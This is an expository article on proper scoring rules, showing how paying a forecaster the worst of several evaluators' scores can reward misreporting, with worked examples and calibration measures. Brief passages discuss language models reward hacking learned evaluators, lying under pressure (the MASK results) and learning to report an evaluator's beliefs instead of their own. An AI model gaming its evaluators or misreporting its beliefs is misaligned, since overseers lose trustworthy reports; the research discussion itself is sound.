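# How optimizing against a worst-case evaluator can stop rewarding honesty

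## Honest reporting, scoring rules and worst-case evaluators

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability forecast after the event. Statisticians have known since the 1950s how to write scoring rules under which forecasters score best, on average, by stating the probability they actually believe. Economists and AI researchers have since looked for similar guarantees for bids, votes and the answers of language models. Each of these settings has an evaluator, which is anything that turns a report or an answer into a score, and its scores can encourage or discourage honesty. Many designs use several evaluators and count only the lowest score, which sometimes removes the incentive for honesty even when each evaluator would provide it if used alone.

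### Honest reports and accurate reports

A report is honest when it matches the reporter's belief and accurate when it matches the world. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call an AI system's answer truthful if it gives the true value of the thing in question, and honest if it gives the value the system considers most probable. Their running example is an AI weather reporter that reads measurements from a station. Suppose the station's wind gauge has jammed at zero. A reporter that doesn't know about the fault and answers "no wind" is honest, but wrong if it is windy. A reporter that knows about the fault, infers a gale from the other instruments and still answers "no wind" is dishonest, even if the air happens to be still. *Did you lie?* (2026), a study of lie detectors for language models, likewise counts a true statement as a lie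 if the speaker believed it was false, and does not count a sincere mistake as one.

In practice, more accurate language models can be less honest. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tested both properties in 27 models available by early 2025. It first gave each model a prompt that supplied a reason to lie about some matter of fact, then asked about the same matter in neutral terms to establish what the model believed. It measured honesty by comparing the answer under pressure with the neutral answers, and accuracy by comparing the neutral answers with the facts. Accuracy tended to rise with the computing power spent on training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). Those models are now old and the figures are weak evidence about current ones, but they show that a test of knowledge is a poor substitute for a test of honesty.

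Judging whether a report is honest requires a belief to compare it with, which is a difficulty for AI systems. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) acknowledges that honesty has no operational meaning where researchers cannot tell what, if anything, a model holds true. Ren and colleagues addressed this by counting a model's answers as beliefs if it gave them consistently when nothing pressured it to lie. The problem is smaller for human forecasters, and the theory of scoring rules assumes that they have a definite probability in mind.

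Writers on scoring rules and auctions call a report "truthful" when it matches what the person privately believes or wants, so "truthful reporting" in their work means honesty, not accuracy.

### The quadratic score

Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, had a practical complaint. Forecasters, he wrote, were "hedging" or "playing the system", because working out which forecast would score well was often easier than working out the weather. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a score meant to give them no reason to do so. For an event that either happens or does not, it amounts to

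S(q, x) = −(x − q)²

where q is the reported probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The best possible score is 0 and the worst is −1. (Brier wrote it as a penalty and added up the squared errors for both outcomes, "rain" and "no rain", so his figures are twice as large and positive.)

Take a forecaster who believes that rain has a 70% chance. If she reports 70%, she scores −0.09 when it rains and −0.49 when it stays dry. Weighted by her own belief, that comes to 0.7 × (−0.09) + 0.3 × (−0.49) = −0.21. If she reports 100%, she scores a perfect 0 when it rains and −1 when it does not, for an average of −0.30. Retreating to a cautious 50% earns −0.25. In general, a forecaster with belief p who reports q expects

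−p(1 − p) − (q − p)²

The first term depends only on how uncertain she is, so her report can't change it. The second is the penalty for misreporting, which is zero only when q = p.

Statisticians call this property properness. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a scoring rule as proper if no report has a higher expected score than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score. A rule that gives every report the same score is proper, because lying gains nothing, but it gives forecasters no reason to be honest. The zero-one score is also proper but not strictly proper. It rewards forecasters when the outcome they rated more likely happens, so someone who believes 70% has the same expected score whether they report 51%, 70% or 99%.

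Many sensible-looking formulas fail even the weaker test. If the score uses the distance between q and x instead of the squared error, a forecaster who believes 70% expects −0.42 from reporting 70% and −0.30 from reporting 100%, so she does best by exaggerating all the way to 100%.

A scoring rule is proper if honest reporting maximizes the forecaster's expected score. In the lecture notes *Convexity and incentive design*, Border explicitly assumes that the forecaster cares only about this expected score. A forecaster who also cares how much her score varies may have reason to misreport her beliefs, even under the quadratic rule.

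### Why properness comes down to convexity

The quadratic score is one of infinitely many proper rules, and a single theorem describes them all. John McCarthy stated a version in 1956 without proof; Gneiting and Raftery give a general one. For a yes-or-no event it goes as follows, leaving aside some conditions on infinite scores. Write G(p) for the expected score of an honest forecaster whose belief is p. The rule is proper exactly when G is convex, meaning that its graph never rises above the straight line joining any two of its points, and when the expected score of a report q under a belief p is

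G(q) + G′(q)(p − q)

This formula gives the height at p of a straight line that touches the graph of G at q and stays on or below it everywhere else. The line's slope, G′(q), is a subgradient, which is the ordinary derivative where the graph is smooth. At a corner, many lines touch the graph from below, and G′(q) can be the slope of any of them. The rule is strictly proper when G is strictly convex, meaning its graph has no straight stretches.

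Under a proper scoring rule, the expected score from honest reporting, G, is a convex function of the forecaster's belief p that it will rain. A fixed report, say 100%, earns one score if it rains and another if it does not. Its expected score weights those two numbers by p and 1 − p, so it traces a straight line as p moves from 0 to 1. Every possible report has such a line, and under a proper rule the honest report's line is the highest at the forecaster's belief. G is therefore the maximum of a set of straight lines, which makes it convex. The argument also works in reverse. If G is convex and the expected score for reporting q follows a line that touches G at q, that line never rises above G. A forecaster with belief p who reports q therefore expects at most G(p), the score she would expect from being honest.

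For the quadratic score, G(p) = p² − p, a curve that is 0 at both ends and −0.25 in the middle. The line that touches it at 100% has slope 1. At a belief of 70%, the line is at −0.30 and the curve is at −0.21, matching the two numbers from the example above. The difference of 0.09 is the expected score lost by exaggerating.

The same result holds beyond weather forecasts, and even beyond probabilities. Frongillo and Kash (2012), in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis*, prove it for any setting in which a fixed report's payoff is a straight-line function of the reporter's private information. That covers many auctions, where the private information is how much a bidder values the goods.

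The theorem also implies that averaging several evaluators preserves the incentive to report honestly if each uses a proper scoring rule. Gneiting and Raftery note that a sum of proper scoring rules is itself proper. If the honest report maximizes each expected score, it also maximizes their total, and therefore their average.

### Why designers take the worst case

Designers often want more than an average can give, partly because of gaming. Any evaluator learned from data contains errors, and a system that searches hard for a high score will tend to find them. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score goes up but the quality of the answer does not. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, study a system that drafts K candidate answers and keeps the one that scores best. The more drafts it makes, the more the winner's score can overstate its quality,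 up to a bound that grows with the square root of log K. If several evaluators make different mistakes, an answer that fools one of them will probably not fool the rest, and counting only the lowest score makes the system even harder to game. Afrin and Shihab list this worst-case scoring among the existing defences, alongside averaging. Neither helps against a mistake that every evaluator shares, because it raises all the scores, including the lowest.

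Designers may also not know which evaluator is the right one. In *U-Calibration*, Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023) consider a weather forecaster whose users have different stakes. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella and someone deciding whether to evacuate a campsite care about errors at different probabilities, so each in effect applies a different scoring rule. They prove that a forecaster who optimizes for the quadratic score alone cannot guarantee all such users low regret, where regret is how much worse a user does than if the forecaster had announced the long-run frequency of rain every day. They propose grading the forecaster by the largest regret under any bounded proper scoring rule. If that value is small, everyone who relies on the forecast has low regret, including users the forecaster doesn't know about.

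Sometimes the uncertainty is about the world itself. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) describes a forecaster who can only say that the chance of rain is between 50% and 70%. A decision-maker given that range still has to act, and could judge each action by the probability in the range that makes it look worst. The paper treats this as one of several options, including averaging. The choice among them depends as much on the decision-maker's attitude to risk as on the facts about rain.

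All of these designs share a form. Call the objective that one evaluator sets on its own a component objective. If Sᵢ(r, x) is the score that evaluator i gives to report r when the outcome is x, a worst-case objective asks the reporter to find

the report r that maximizes minᵢ E[Sᵢ(r, x)]

where E stands for the average over outcomes. With penalties in place of scores, the reporter minimizes the largest expected penalty, which is where the usual name "minimax" comes from. In some settings i runs over models of the world or over tests, and the form stays the same.

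This objective is easy to confuse with E[minᵢ Sᵢ(r, x)], in which the designer takes the lowest score for each outcome (the pointwise minimum) and then averages. The result is never higher than the lowest average and is usually lower. Whether the designer takes the minimum before or after averaging determines whether the objective still rewards honesty, as a short proof about forecasters shows.

### Evaluators for language models

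A forecast of rain can be checked by evening, but many questions that people ask language models have no outcome to check the answer against, so developers build a substitute. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a reward model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, each labelled with a person's choice, and gives higher scores to the kind of answer that people choose. In one of their examples, a person asked who the president of South Africa was and preferred an answer that named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source over one that read only "Jacob Zuma". Such comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score a reward model gives leaves it fitting the data equally well. This shift is harmless with a single model, but with several it can change which one gives the lowest score,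 so designers have to put the models on a common scale before the minimum is meaningful.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses this score to train the language model. The developer adjusts the language model so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the language model's starting behaviour. Liu and colleagues give reward hacking as one reason for the penalty, because the language model may otherwise exploit the reward model's weaknesses instead of giving better answers.

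Debate replaces the learned score with a judge's verdict. Two AI systems defend competing answers, and each is trained to convince the judge, who may be a person or another model. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed the method in 2018, hoping that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose.

The premise that each evaluator favours honesty is much less secure for reward models and debate judges than for the quadratic score. A proper scoring rule favours honesty by construction, but a reward model or debate judge does so only as far as its judgment is sound. Friedl and colleagues prove that if an evaluator makes mistakes during training which a system can learn to predict, every sufficiently capable system will report what the evaluator believes instead of what the system itself believes. Even if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training, a training method that selects only for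 capability may still produce a system that imitates the evaluator if the evaluator would err in some situation outside the training data.

Suppose, though, that the premise holds and an honest report is the best reply to each evaluator taken alone. Does optimizing against the worst case over these evaluators also favour honesty?

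## A forecaster paid by the lowest of several scoring rules

Whether a forecaster does best by reporting honestly depends on when the designer picks the worst scoring rule. If the worst rule is the one with the lowest expected score under her own belief, honesty remains her best policy. If the designer waits for the outcome and then pays the lowest score, or picks a rule after seeing her report, she can often gain by misreporting, even though every rule on the list is proper. The proofs and numbers below are derived from the definitions unless a source is named.

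One reason to use several scoring rules is that two proper rules can rank the same pair of imperfect forecasts in opposite orders. Pic, Dombry and colleagues (2024) point out in *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* that studies have repeatedly found that no single rule captures everything that matters about a forecast, and they recommend comparing forecasts on several. A designer who also wants to pay the forecaster must then turn those scores into one.

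As before, p is the forecaster's belief, q her report and x the outcome, and she cares only about her expected score.

### The lowest expected score

Suppose the forecaster knows the list of rules but not which one the designer will use, and she is a pessimist who judges each report by its lowest expected score. Write Eᵢ(q) for the expected score of report q under rule i, calculated with her belief p. The proof that the honest report maximizes minᵢ Eᵢ(q) takes three lines:

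1. Let k be the rule that gives the honest report its lowest expected score, so that minᵢ Eᵢ(p) = Eₖ(p).
2. Rule k is proper, so Eₖ(q) ≤ Eₖ(p) for every report q.
3. A minimum is never higher than any of its members, so minᵢ Eᵢ(q) ≤ Eₖ(q) ≤ Eₖ(p) = minᵢ Eᵢ(p).

If the list is finite and every rule on it is strictly proper, the inequality in the second line is strict for every false report, so honesty is the only best policy. If the list is infinite, the inequality may not be strict. For example, the rules (1 − (x − q)²)/n for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on are each strictly proper, but their expected scores shrink towards zero as n grows, so the greatest lower bound is 0 whatever she reports.

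The same argument applies to functions other than the minimum. An honest report maximizes every Eᵢ at once, so it also maximizes any function of the expected scores that never falls when its inputs rise, such as their median, second-lowest value or total. Honesty is the unique optimum if all the rules are strictly proper and the function rises whenever all of its inputs do.

This kind of pessimism can even produce honesty from rules that discourage it. Consider two improper variants of the quadratic score:

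U = −(x − q)² + 0.2(q − x)
D = −(x − q)² − 0.2(q − x)

Under U alone, a forecaster who believes 50% does best to report 60%, and under D alone she does best to report 40%. But the lower of the two expected scores is

−p(1 − p) − (q − p)² − 0.2|q − p|

which is highest at q = p. Whichever way she shades her report, one of the two rules penalizes the move, and that is the rule she worries about. So properness of every component is enough for honesty here, but it isn't necessary.

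Economists have found something similar in employment contracts. In *Ambiguous Contracts* (2023), an employer announces several payment schemes without saying which will apply, and the worker judges each action by the scheme with the lowest expected payment for it. According to *Succinct Ambiguous Contracts* (2025), which studies the same kind of worker, Dütting and colleagues showed that announcing a set of schemes loosens the conditions for getting a worker to take a given action. But the worker must believe the employer might use the worst scheme. If the employer would do better under another scheme, the worker may expect that one instead, so *Ambiguous Contracts* restricts the employer to sets that avoid this problem.

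Only the forecaster can work out which rule has the lowest expected score, because nobody else knows p. A designer who wants to pick the worst rule therefore has to base the choice on something observable, either the outcome or the report.

### The lowest score after the outcome

Let the designer wait until the day is over, score the report under every rule and pay the lowest result. Take two rules:

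A = −(x − q)²
B = 3x − 3(x − q)²

Suppose rule A is the quadratic score, and rule B triples it and adds 3 points if it rains. Neither change affects which report is best, since tripling all the expected scores preserves their order and the added points depend only on the weather, which the forecaster can't influence. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) calls two rules equivalent if they differ only in these ways. A forecaster paid by either rule alone would give the same honest report.

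If it rains, A comes to −(1 − q)² and B to 3 − 3(1 − q)², so A is lower by at least 1. If it stays dry, A comes to −q² and B to −3q², so B is lower unless q is zero. The forecaster therefore expects

−p(1 − q)² − 3(1 − p)q²

Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives 2p(1 − q) = 6(1 − p)q, and hence

q = p/(3 − 2p)

If she believes the probability is 50%, her best report is 25%. Her expected score is then −0.5 × 0.5625 − 1.5 × 0.0625 = −0.375, compared with −0.50 for reporting 50%. If she believes 75%, her best report is 50%, and if she believes 90%, it is 75%. Her best report matches her belief only when she is certain that the event will or won't happen.

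Brier complained about this kind of hedging, and *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour* (2026) notes that proper rules prevent it. Paying her the lower of A and B brings it back, because an error now costs her three times as much on a dry day as on a rainy one, so she shifts her forecast towards dry.

The three-line proof fails because neither rule gives the lowest score on both rainy and dry days. For an honest report of 50%, A has an expected score of −0.25 and B has one of 0.75, so the lowest expected score is −0.25. The expected lowest score is −0.50, because the designer takes A's result on rainy days and B's on dry ones. The previous argument needed only a non-decreasing function, and the minimum is one, but the designer now applies it to realized scores instead of expected ones, which requires much more of the function. *Aligning the Evaluation of Probabilistic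 Predictions with Downstream Value* (2025) considers continuous functions of a single realized score and proves that the only ones guaranteed to keep the score proper are those that multiply it by a positive number and add a constant.

Statisticians know the same distortion from judging forecasts mainly by how they did on extreme events, which Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) discuss in *Forecaster's Dilemma*. They cite a result by Gneiting and Ranjan about what happens if a designer multiplies a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome. The forecaster then does best by multiplying her belief by the weights and rescaling it to add up to one, instead of reporting the belief itself. The lower of A and B is such a score, with a weight of 1 on rain and 3 on dry weather. Multiplying p by 1 and 1 − p by 3 and rescaling gives p/(3 − 2p) again.

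Their simulation shows how misleading this can be. One forecaster knew the mean of the distribution that produced each outcome, and another deliberately added 2.5 to that mean. Over 10,000 cases, the first had an average error of 0.64 and the second 2.51. On the largest 5% of outcomes alone, the second had the lower average error, 1.16 against the first's 1.35.

At least one forecasting company has noticed such an opening in practice. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) examined a participation-weighted version of the Brier score that was improper. In one of its scenarios, moving a forecast from 60% to 75% improved the score by 12%, a small gain for such a large distortion. By comparison, the best misreport in the example with A and B cuts the expected loss by a quarter. According to the paper, the gap would probably matter more under strong optimization pressure,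 for instance when analysts search the data for the best-scoring way to combine forecasts. The company, Good Judgment Inc., already knew about the flaw and had raised it with IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, during a forecasting programme, but other participants voted not to fix it.

A designer who knows about the problem can fix it. *Properization* (2018) shows that, under the usual regularity conditions, any scoring rule can be modified to make honesty optimal. The designer asks for the forecaster's belief, works out which report someone with that belief would expect to score best, and scores that report instead of the stated one. With A and B, the designer would treat a stated 50% as a report of 25%. The forecaster gains nothing by shading her number, because the designer already makes the best adjustment for her. For this to work, the designer must know every rule on the list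 and be right that she is maximizing her expected score.

Scoring forecasts in batches also helps. Suppose the forecaster submits forecasts for several days at once, believes that each day has an independent 50% chance of rain, and receives the lower of her total under A and her total under B. For batches of up to five days, B gives the lower total at her best report only if it never rains. With N days in the batch, that best report is

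0.5/(1 + 2 × 0.5ᴺ)

This comes to 25% for one day, 33% for two and 47% for five. As batches grow longer, each rule's average score approaches its expected score. The designer therefore comes closer to picking the rule with the lowest expected score, and the forecaster's best report approaches 50%.

Honesty remains optimal for a single forecast if the same rule gives the honest report its lowest score whether or not it rains. An honest forecaster then earns what that rule pays. If she misreports, she earns at most what that rule pays for the false report, and because the rule is proper, her expected pay is no higher. For example, subtracting a fixed penalty from A's scores gives a second rule that always pays less than A, so honesty remains optimal when she is paid the lower of the two scores.

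### The lowest score according to the report

A designer may have to name the rule before the outcome. One way is to take the report at face value, calculate what each rule would pay on average if q were the true probability, and choose the one that would pay least. Keep A, and replace B with

C = 0.4 − 3(x − q)²

If the report is true, A pays −q(1 − q) on average and C pays 0.4 − 3q(1 − q). C pays less than A when q(1 − q) is greater than 0.2, which means q is between about 27.6% and 72.4%. Outside that range, the designer picks A.

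A forecaster who believes 50% and reports it is paid by rule C, and expects 0.4 − 0.75 = −0.35. If she reports 27% instead, she is paid by rule A and expects −0.25 − 0.23² ≈ −0.30. Misreporting lowers her expected payment under A by about 0.05, but she gains 0.10 by being paid under A rather than C.

The same trick works in the other direction. Someone who is certain that it will stay dry earns 0 by saying so, because the designer picks A. If she reports 28%, the designer picks C, and she earns 0.4 − 3 × 0.28² ≈ 0.16. Repeating the calculation for every belief shows that all forecasters who think rain is less likely than not do best by reporting a number very close to 27.6%. Those with lower beliefs report just above it to get C, and those with higher beliefs report just below it to get A. Forecasters who think rain is more likely than not report numbers close to 72.4% in the same way. Honesty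 is optimal only for forecasters whose belief is exactly 27.6% or 72.4%. The designer learns little more than roughly which side of 50% the forecaster is on.

The convexity theorem explains why. It requires an honest forecaster's expected score to be a convex function of her belief, but here that function is the lower of two convex curves, one for A and one for C, and the lower of two convex curves need not be convex. At a belief of 20% it stands at −0.16 and at 40% it stands at −0.32, so the straight line between those points passes through −0.24 at 30%. The function itself is at −0.23 there, above the line. It has an outward-pointing corner at 27.6%, where the steeper curve for C takes over, and forecasters on each side of the corner gain by reporting as if they were on the other. (The higher of two convex curves is always convex, which is why a designer could safely let the forecaster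 choose the rule.)

The proof that honesty is optimal for the pessimistic forecaster still holds, even though her honest expected score is the lower of the same two curves, corner included. The two cases differ in how a false report is scored. If the pessimist believes 50% and considers reporting 27%, she still applies C, the worse rule under her actual belief, and expects −0.51. When the designer chooses the rule based on the report, the same misreport switches the rule to A. The convexity theorem doesn't cover the pessimist because it assumes that a fixed report's expected score follows a straight line as the belief changes, and hers follows the lowest of several lines.

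Neither way of picking the rule is always safer than the other. For a forecaster who believes 50%, the best reports are:

| Rules on the list | Lowest expected score under her belief | Lowest score after the outcome | Lowest score according to the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| A and C | 50% | 50% | next to 27.6% or 72.4% |

With A and B, honesty remains the forecaster's best choice when the designer picks the rule based on her report, because A pays less than B for any positive probability she reports. With A and C, when the designer picks the rule after the outcome, honesty is best at a belief of 50%, because an honest report then scores lower under C whether or not it rains. But at a belief of 30%, an honest report scores lower under C if it rains and under A if it stays dry. She then does best to report about 45%, which gives an expected score of −0.295, compared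 with −0.384 for an honest report.

### When the lowest rule leaves ties

Taking the lowest score can also weaken the incentive for honesty without reversing it. Combine these two rules:

Q = 1 − (x − q)²
T = 0.5 if the outcome is the one the forecaster rated more likely, and −0.5 if it is not

Q is the quadratic score plus one point, and T is the zero-one score, which is proper but not strictly proper, minus half a point. Q is always higher than T. When the report is on the right side of 50%, Q gives more than 0.75 and T gives 0.5. When it is on the wrong side, Q gives at least 0 and T gives −0.5. The designer therefore picks T at any of the three moments, and Q never affects the forecaster's pay.

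As under the zero-one score, any report on the same side of 50% as her belief therefore does as well as an honest one. She gains nothing by lying or by working out whether the chance is nearer 60% or 90%. If she wants to sound confident or please a client, she can adjust her report on that side of 50% without lowering her expected pay.

Ties like this are likely when the evaluators are people making simple decisions. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if someone chooses the action that looks best given a forecast, their payoff is a proper scoring rule for the forecaster. When the person has only two options, the report affects the payoff only by being above or below some cut-off. In one example, a bettor facing nine-to-one odds places the same bet for every forecast above 10%, so reports of 15% and 95% give the bettor the same payoff.

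They use a family of such rules, one for each cut-off v between 0 and 1. A forecaster with belief p expects |p − v| if her report q is on the same side of v as her belief, and −|p − v| if it is on the other side. T is the rule with its cut-off at 50%. As more cut-offs are added to the list, fewer false reports tie with honesty for a pessimistic forecaster, because fewer are on the same side of every cut-off as her belief. If the list contains every cut-off, some lie between any false report and the truth, and the lowest expected score for that report is −|q − p|, while the lowest for an honest report is zero. A worst case over rules that are not strictly proper on their own can therefore create a strict incentive for honesty, provided that at least one rule separates each pair of reports.

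### Weighted averages

Averaging avoids these problems. Let the designer fix a weight w between 0 and 1 in advance and pay wA + (1 − w)B. The forecaster expects

3(1 − w)p − (3 − 2w)[p(1 − p) + (q − p)²]

Her report appears only in the term (q − p)², whose coefficient is negative for every such w, so her best report is p. With equal weights and a belief of 50%, honesty earns 0.25 and reporting 25% earns 0.125. The argument that a sum of proper rules is proper also works with fixed weights. Pic and colleagues state the result for any number of proper rules with non-negative weights, and add that one strictly proper rule with a positive weight makes the sum strictly proper. Averaging Q and T gives her a strict incentive to report p, while taking their minimum gives her none.

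The designer could also pick one rule at random, using the weights as probabilities. This is equivalent to the average for a forecaster who cares only about her expected score.

But the weights on the rules have to stay fixed. Paying the lowest score puts all the weight on one rule, and this can stop rewarding honesty because which rule gets the weight depends on the outcome or the report. Lerch and colleagues describe a way to emphasize extreme events while keeping the weights fixed. A forecast of a quantity such as inflation implies a probability that the figure will stay below 1%, below 2% and so on. The designer scores each of these probabilities with the quadratic rule and gives more weight to the thresholds that matter most, regardless of the outcome. In their simulation, this put the honest forecaster back ahead of the exaggerator, with an average penalty of 0.018 against 0.575.

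An average depends on the scales of the rules in it, so a rule with large numbers can swamp the others. Ziel and Berk (2019), in *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation*, faced this problem when combining a score for each variable's own distribution with a score for how the variables move together. They multiplied the two instead, arguing that a function which rises suitably in both scores preserves strict properness, and Pic and colleagues repeat the point. The argument holds for a product of expected scores, for the same reason that it holds for any non-decreasing function of them. It does not always hold for a product of realized scores, which is what a forecaster would receive. For example, if the quadratic penalty is multiplied by itself, a forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance minimizes her expected penalty by reporting about 57%.

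Averages can also remove ties. If the designer averages the cut-off rules over every v from 0 to 1 with equal weight, a report of q earns

1/2 − (x − q)²

which is the quadratic score plus a constant. Each cut-off rule leaves a wide range of reports tied, and their average has a single best report for every belief. Kleinberg and colleagues show that, for yes-or-no events, weighted combinations of these rules can approximate every bounded proper scoring rule, apart from terms that don't affect the forecaster's incentives.

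## Calibration scored by the decision-maker who does worst

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as her forecasts imply. For example, it should rain on about 30% of the days when she says 30%. Anyone can check this from her record without knowing what she believed. The standard measure, expected calibration error, groups the days by the forecast she gave, compares the number of rainy days in each group with the number she implied, and adds up the differences. If she said 30% on 100 days and it rained on 36 of them, those days add 6 to her error.

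Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. Where it rains on half of all days, someone who says 50% every morning is perfectly calibrated but gives no hint about when to carry an umbrella. U-calibration error, the grade that Kleinberg and colleagues proposed, is instead the regret of whichever possible user does worst. Write each user's proper scoring rule as a penalty S(q, x) between −1 and 1, where lower is better. Over a run of days t = 1, 2, …, T,

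U-calibration error = max over S of [Σ S(qₜ, xₜ) − min over b of Σ S(b, xₜ)]

The expression in brackets is one user's regret, where b is the fixed forecast that would have served that user best in hindsight. Because S is proper, the best b is always the base rate, the share of days on which it rained.

Kleinberg and colleagues give a randomized forecasting method that keeps this error to the order of √T, even if an adversary fixed the weather in advance. No method can achieve that bound for expected calibration error.

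### Honesty under a single rule

For a fixed rule S, honesty minimizes expected regret. The benchmark depends only on the weather, so the forecaster can lower her expected regret only by lowering her expected penalty. She minimizes that penalty by stating each day's probability given everything that has happened so far, because S is proper and today's forecast doesn't change tomorrow's weather. This holds for every S, so the three-line proof for the pessimistic forecaster applies here too, and honesty also minimizes the largest expected regret.

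The argument requires outcomes that don't depend on the forecasts. Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024), in *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*, describe an adversary who flips a fair coin for the first outcome and chooses the rest based on the forecaster's first forecast. If that forecast was 0%, every later outcome is 0. Otherwise, the adversary keeps flipping the coin. An honest forecaster says 50% and faces coin flips to the end, while one who always says 0% can be wrong only about the first outcome. The researchers regard this adversary as highly contrived, and their results assume that outcomes don't respond to forecasts.

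Even then, U-calibration error doesn't reward honesty, because the worst rule is chosen after the outcomes are known, just as the designer waits to see the weather and then gives the lowest score.

### A hundred fair flips, then a hundred certain heads

Haghtalab and colleagues prove this with a sequence of coin flips. The first half are flips of a fair coin, and the second half are flips of a two-headed coin. The forecaster knows which coin is flipped in each round. With 200 rounds, an honest forecaster gives heads a 50% chance in each of the first 100 rounds and a 100% chance in each of the last 100.

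One user has two options and a cut-off at 50%. The penalty is −1 when the forecast is on the right side of 50%, 1 when it is on the wrong side, and 0 when it is exactly 50%. H is the number of heads among the fair flips. With the honest forecasts, this user's total penalty is 0 in the first half and −100 in the second. The base rate is above 50%, so repeating it would have given a penalty of −1 for each of the 100 + H heads and 1 for each of the 100 − H tails, or −2H in total. The user's regret is therefore −100 − (−2H) = 2(H − 50).

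That averages zero, since H averages 50. But the list of rules also includes a trivial one that gives every forecast a penalty of 0, so its regret is always 0. If 55 of the fair flips land heads, the cut-off rule gives a regret of 10, so the U-calibration error is at least 10. If 45 do, the cut-off rule gives −10, but the trivial rule keeps the error from going below 0. Runs with few heads therefore don't offset runs with many, and the honest forecaster's expected error is at least the average of 2(H − 50) with its negative values set to zero. That average is 3.98 for 200 rounds and grows as roughly 0.28√T, reaching 40 at 20,000 rounds.

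The strategic forecaster in the paper's appendix says 62.5% for every fair flip. She keeps saying 62.5% for the two-headed flips until the number of heads at that forecast is within one of the number it implied, and then she switches to 100%. Suppose exactly 50 fair flips land heads. Her forecasts implied 62.5 heads, so she is 12.5 short, and each two-headed flip she forecasts at 62.5% closes the gap by 0.375. After 31 of them the gap is 0.875 and she switches. By the end, she has forecast 62.5% on 131 rounds, of which 81 (61.8%) were heads, and 100% on 69 rounds that were all heads.

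To bound her error, Haghtalab and colleagues let the benchmark use a different fixed forecast for each of these two groups of rounds, which can only raise the regret. The 100% group adds no regret. In the 62.5% group, the regret under a bounded proper rule is at most four times the gap between the implied and actual numbers of heads, and that gap is at most 1. Her error is therefore at most 4, except in runs whose probability shrinks exponentially as T grows. The honest forecaster's error is not bounded by a constant in this way.

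At 200 rounds, the strategic forecaster's ceiling of 4 is no lower than the honest forecaster's floor of 3.98, so these two bounds prove a gap only for longer sequences. But the ceiling is loose. In the run with 50 heads, the strategic forecaster's U-calibration error is zero. She forecasts 62.5% on rounds where heads come up 61.8% of the time, and the base rate is 75%. Any cut-off that puts 62.5% on the wrong side of 61.8% also puts 75% on the wrong side, so no user would have done better with the base rate. The same reasoning covers more than 99% of runs. Including the rare runs in which she sees too many heads to recover, her expected error at 200 rounds is below 1.

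Haghtalab and colleagues call the difference between the honest penalty and the best strategic penalty a truthfulness gap. In this example, users of an honest forecaster lose very little, since a regret of 40 over 20,000 rounds is 0.002 points per round. But the gap distorts comparisons between forecasters, because the one who misreports gets the better grade.

### Using a known outcome to cancel bad luck

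Many other calibration errors have a similar flaw, which a simpler example shows. Every three rounds, we flip a fair coin, then a coin with tails on both sides, then a coin with heads on both sides. The honest forecasts are 50%, 0% and 100%. Over 300 rounds, the honest forecaster says 50% for the 100 fair flips. The number of heads in those flips typically differs from 50 by about 4, and that difference is her expected calibration error.

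A strategic forecaster also starts each block with 50%. If the fair coin lands heads, she says 50% again for the certain tail and 100% for the certain head. If it lands tails, she says 0% for the certain tail and 50% for the certain head. Either way, each block contains two forecasts of 50%, one followed by heads and the other by tails. Her calibration error is zero in every run because she offsets the fair coin's result by misreporting an outcome she already knows.

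The gap is much larger if the random coins have different biases. Suppose each has its own probability of heads between 25% and 75%. An honest forecaster then gives each of these probabilities only once, and since a single flip is either heads or tails, each forecast misses by at least 0.25. Her expected calibration error is at least 25 over 300 rounds and grows in proportion to T. The strategic forecaster says 50% for every biased coin, uses the certain outcomes as before and still gets zero.

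Smooth calibration error avoids the second problem by pooling similar forecasts. It is the largest value of

Σ w(qₜ)(xₜ − qₜ)

over all weightings w between −1 and 1 that change only gradually with the forecast. The honest forecaster still pays about √T for the luck of the flips, though, and Haghtalab and colleagues show that this goes well beyond contrived examples. Whenever outcomes are independent and no probability is close to 0 or 1, honesty costs on the order of √T, while some strategy keeps the error to a power of log T.

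Smooth calibration error is also a worst case, but its components don't favour honesty when used alone. For example, weighting every forecast by 1 gives total outcomes minus total forecasts, which a forecaster could lower by always saying 100%. U-calibration error shows more clearly how taking the worst case can remove an incentive to be honest, because honesty is optimal under every scoring rule it contains.

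### Scoring random subsets of rounds

Going back to the quadratic penalty would avoid all this, but that penalty doesn't measure calibration. Haghtalab and colleagues require a calibration measure to be complete, meaning that the error per round becomes negligible for accurate forecasts, and sound, meaning that it doesn't for systematically wrong ones. The quadratic penalty isn't complete, because someone who honestly forecasts 200 fair coin flips at 50% is perfectly accurate and is still penalized 50 points.

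Their repair is subsampled smooth calibration error, which includes each round in a subset with a 50% chance, computes the smooth calibration error on that subset, and averages over all possible subsets. A forecaster can no longer reliably cancel a bad flip, because the subset may include the flip but leave out the round she used to cancel it.

The blocks of three show how well this can work. The honest forecaster has 100 rounds at 50%, and which of them land heads is random. The strategic forecaster has 200 rounds at 50%, exactly half of them heads, but a random subset rarely contains equal numbers of heads and tails. The two forecasters' errors have the same distribution, with an expected value of 2.82 over 300 rounds, so the misreporting gains nothing.

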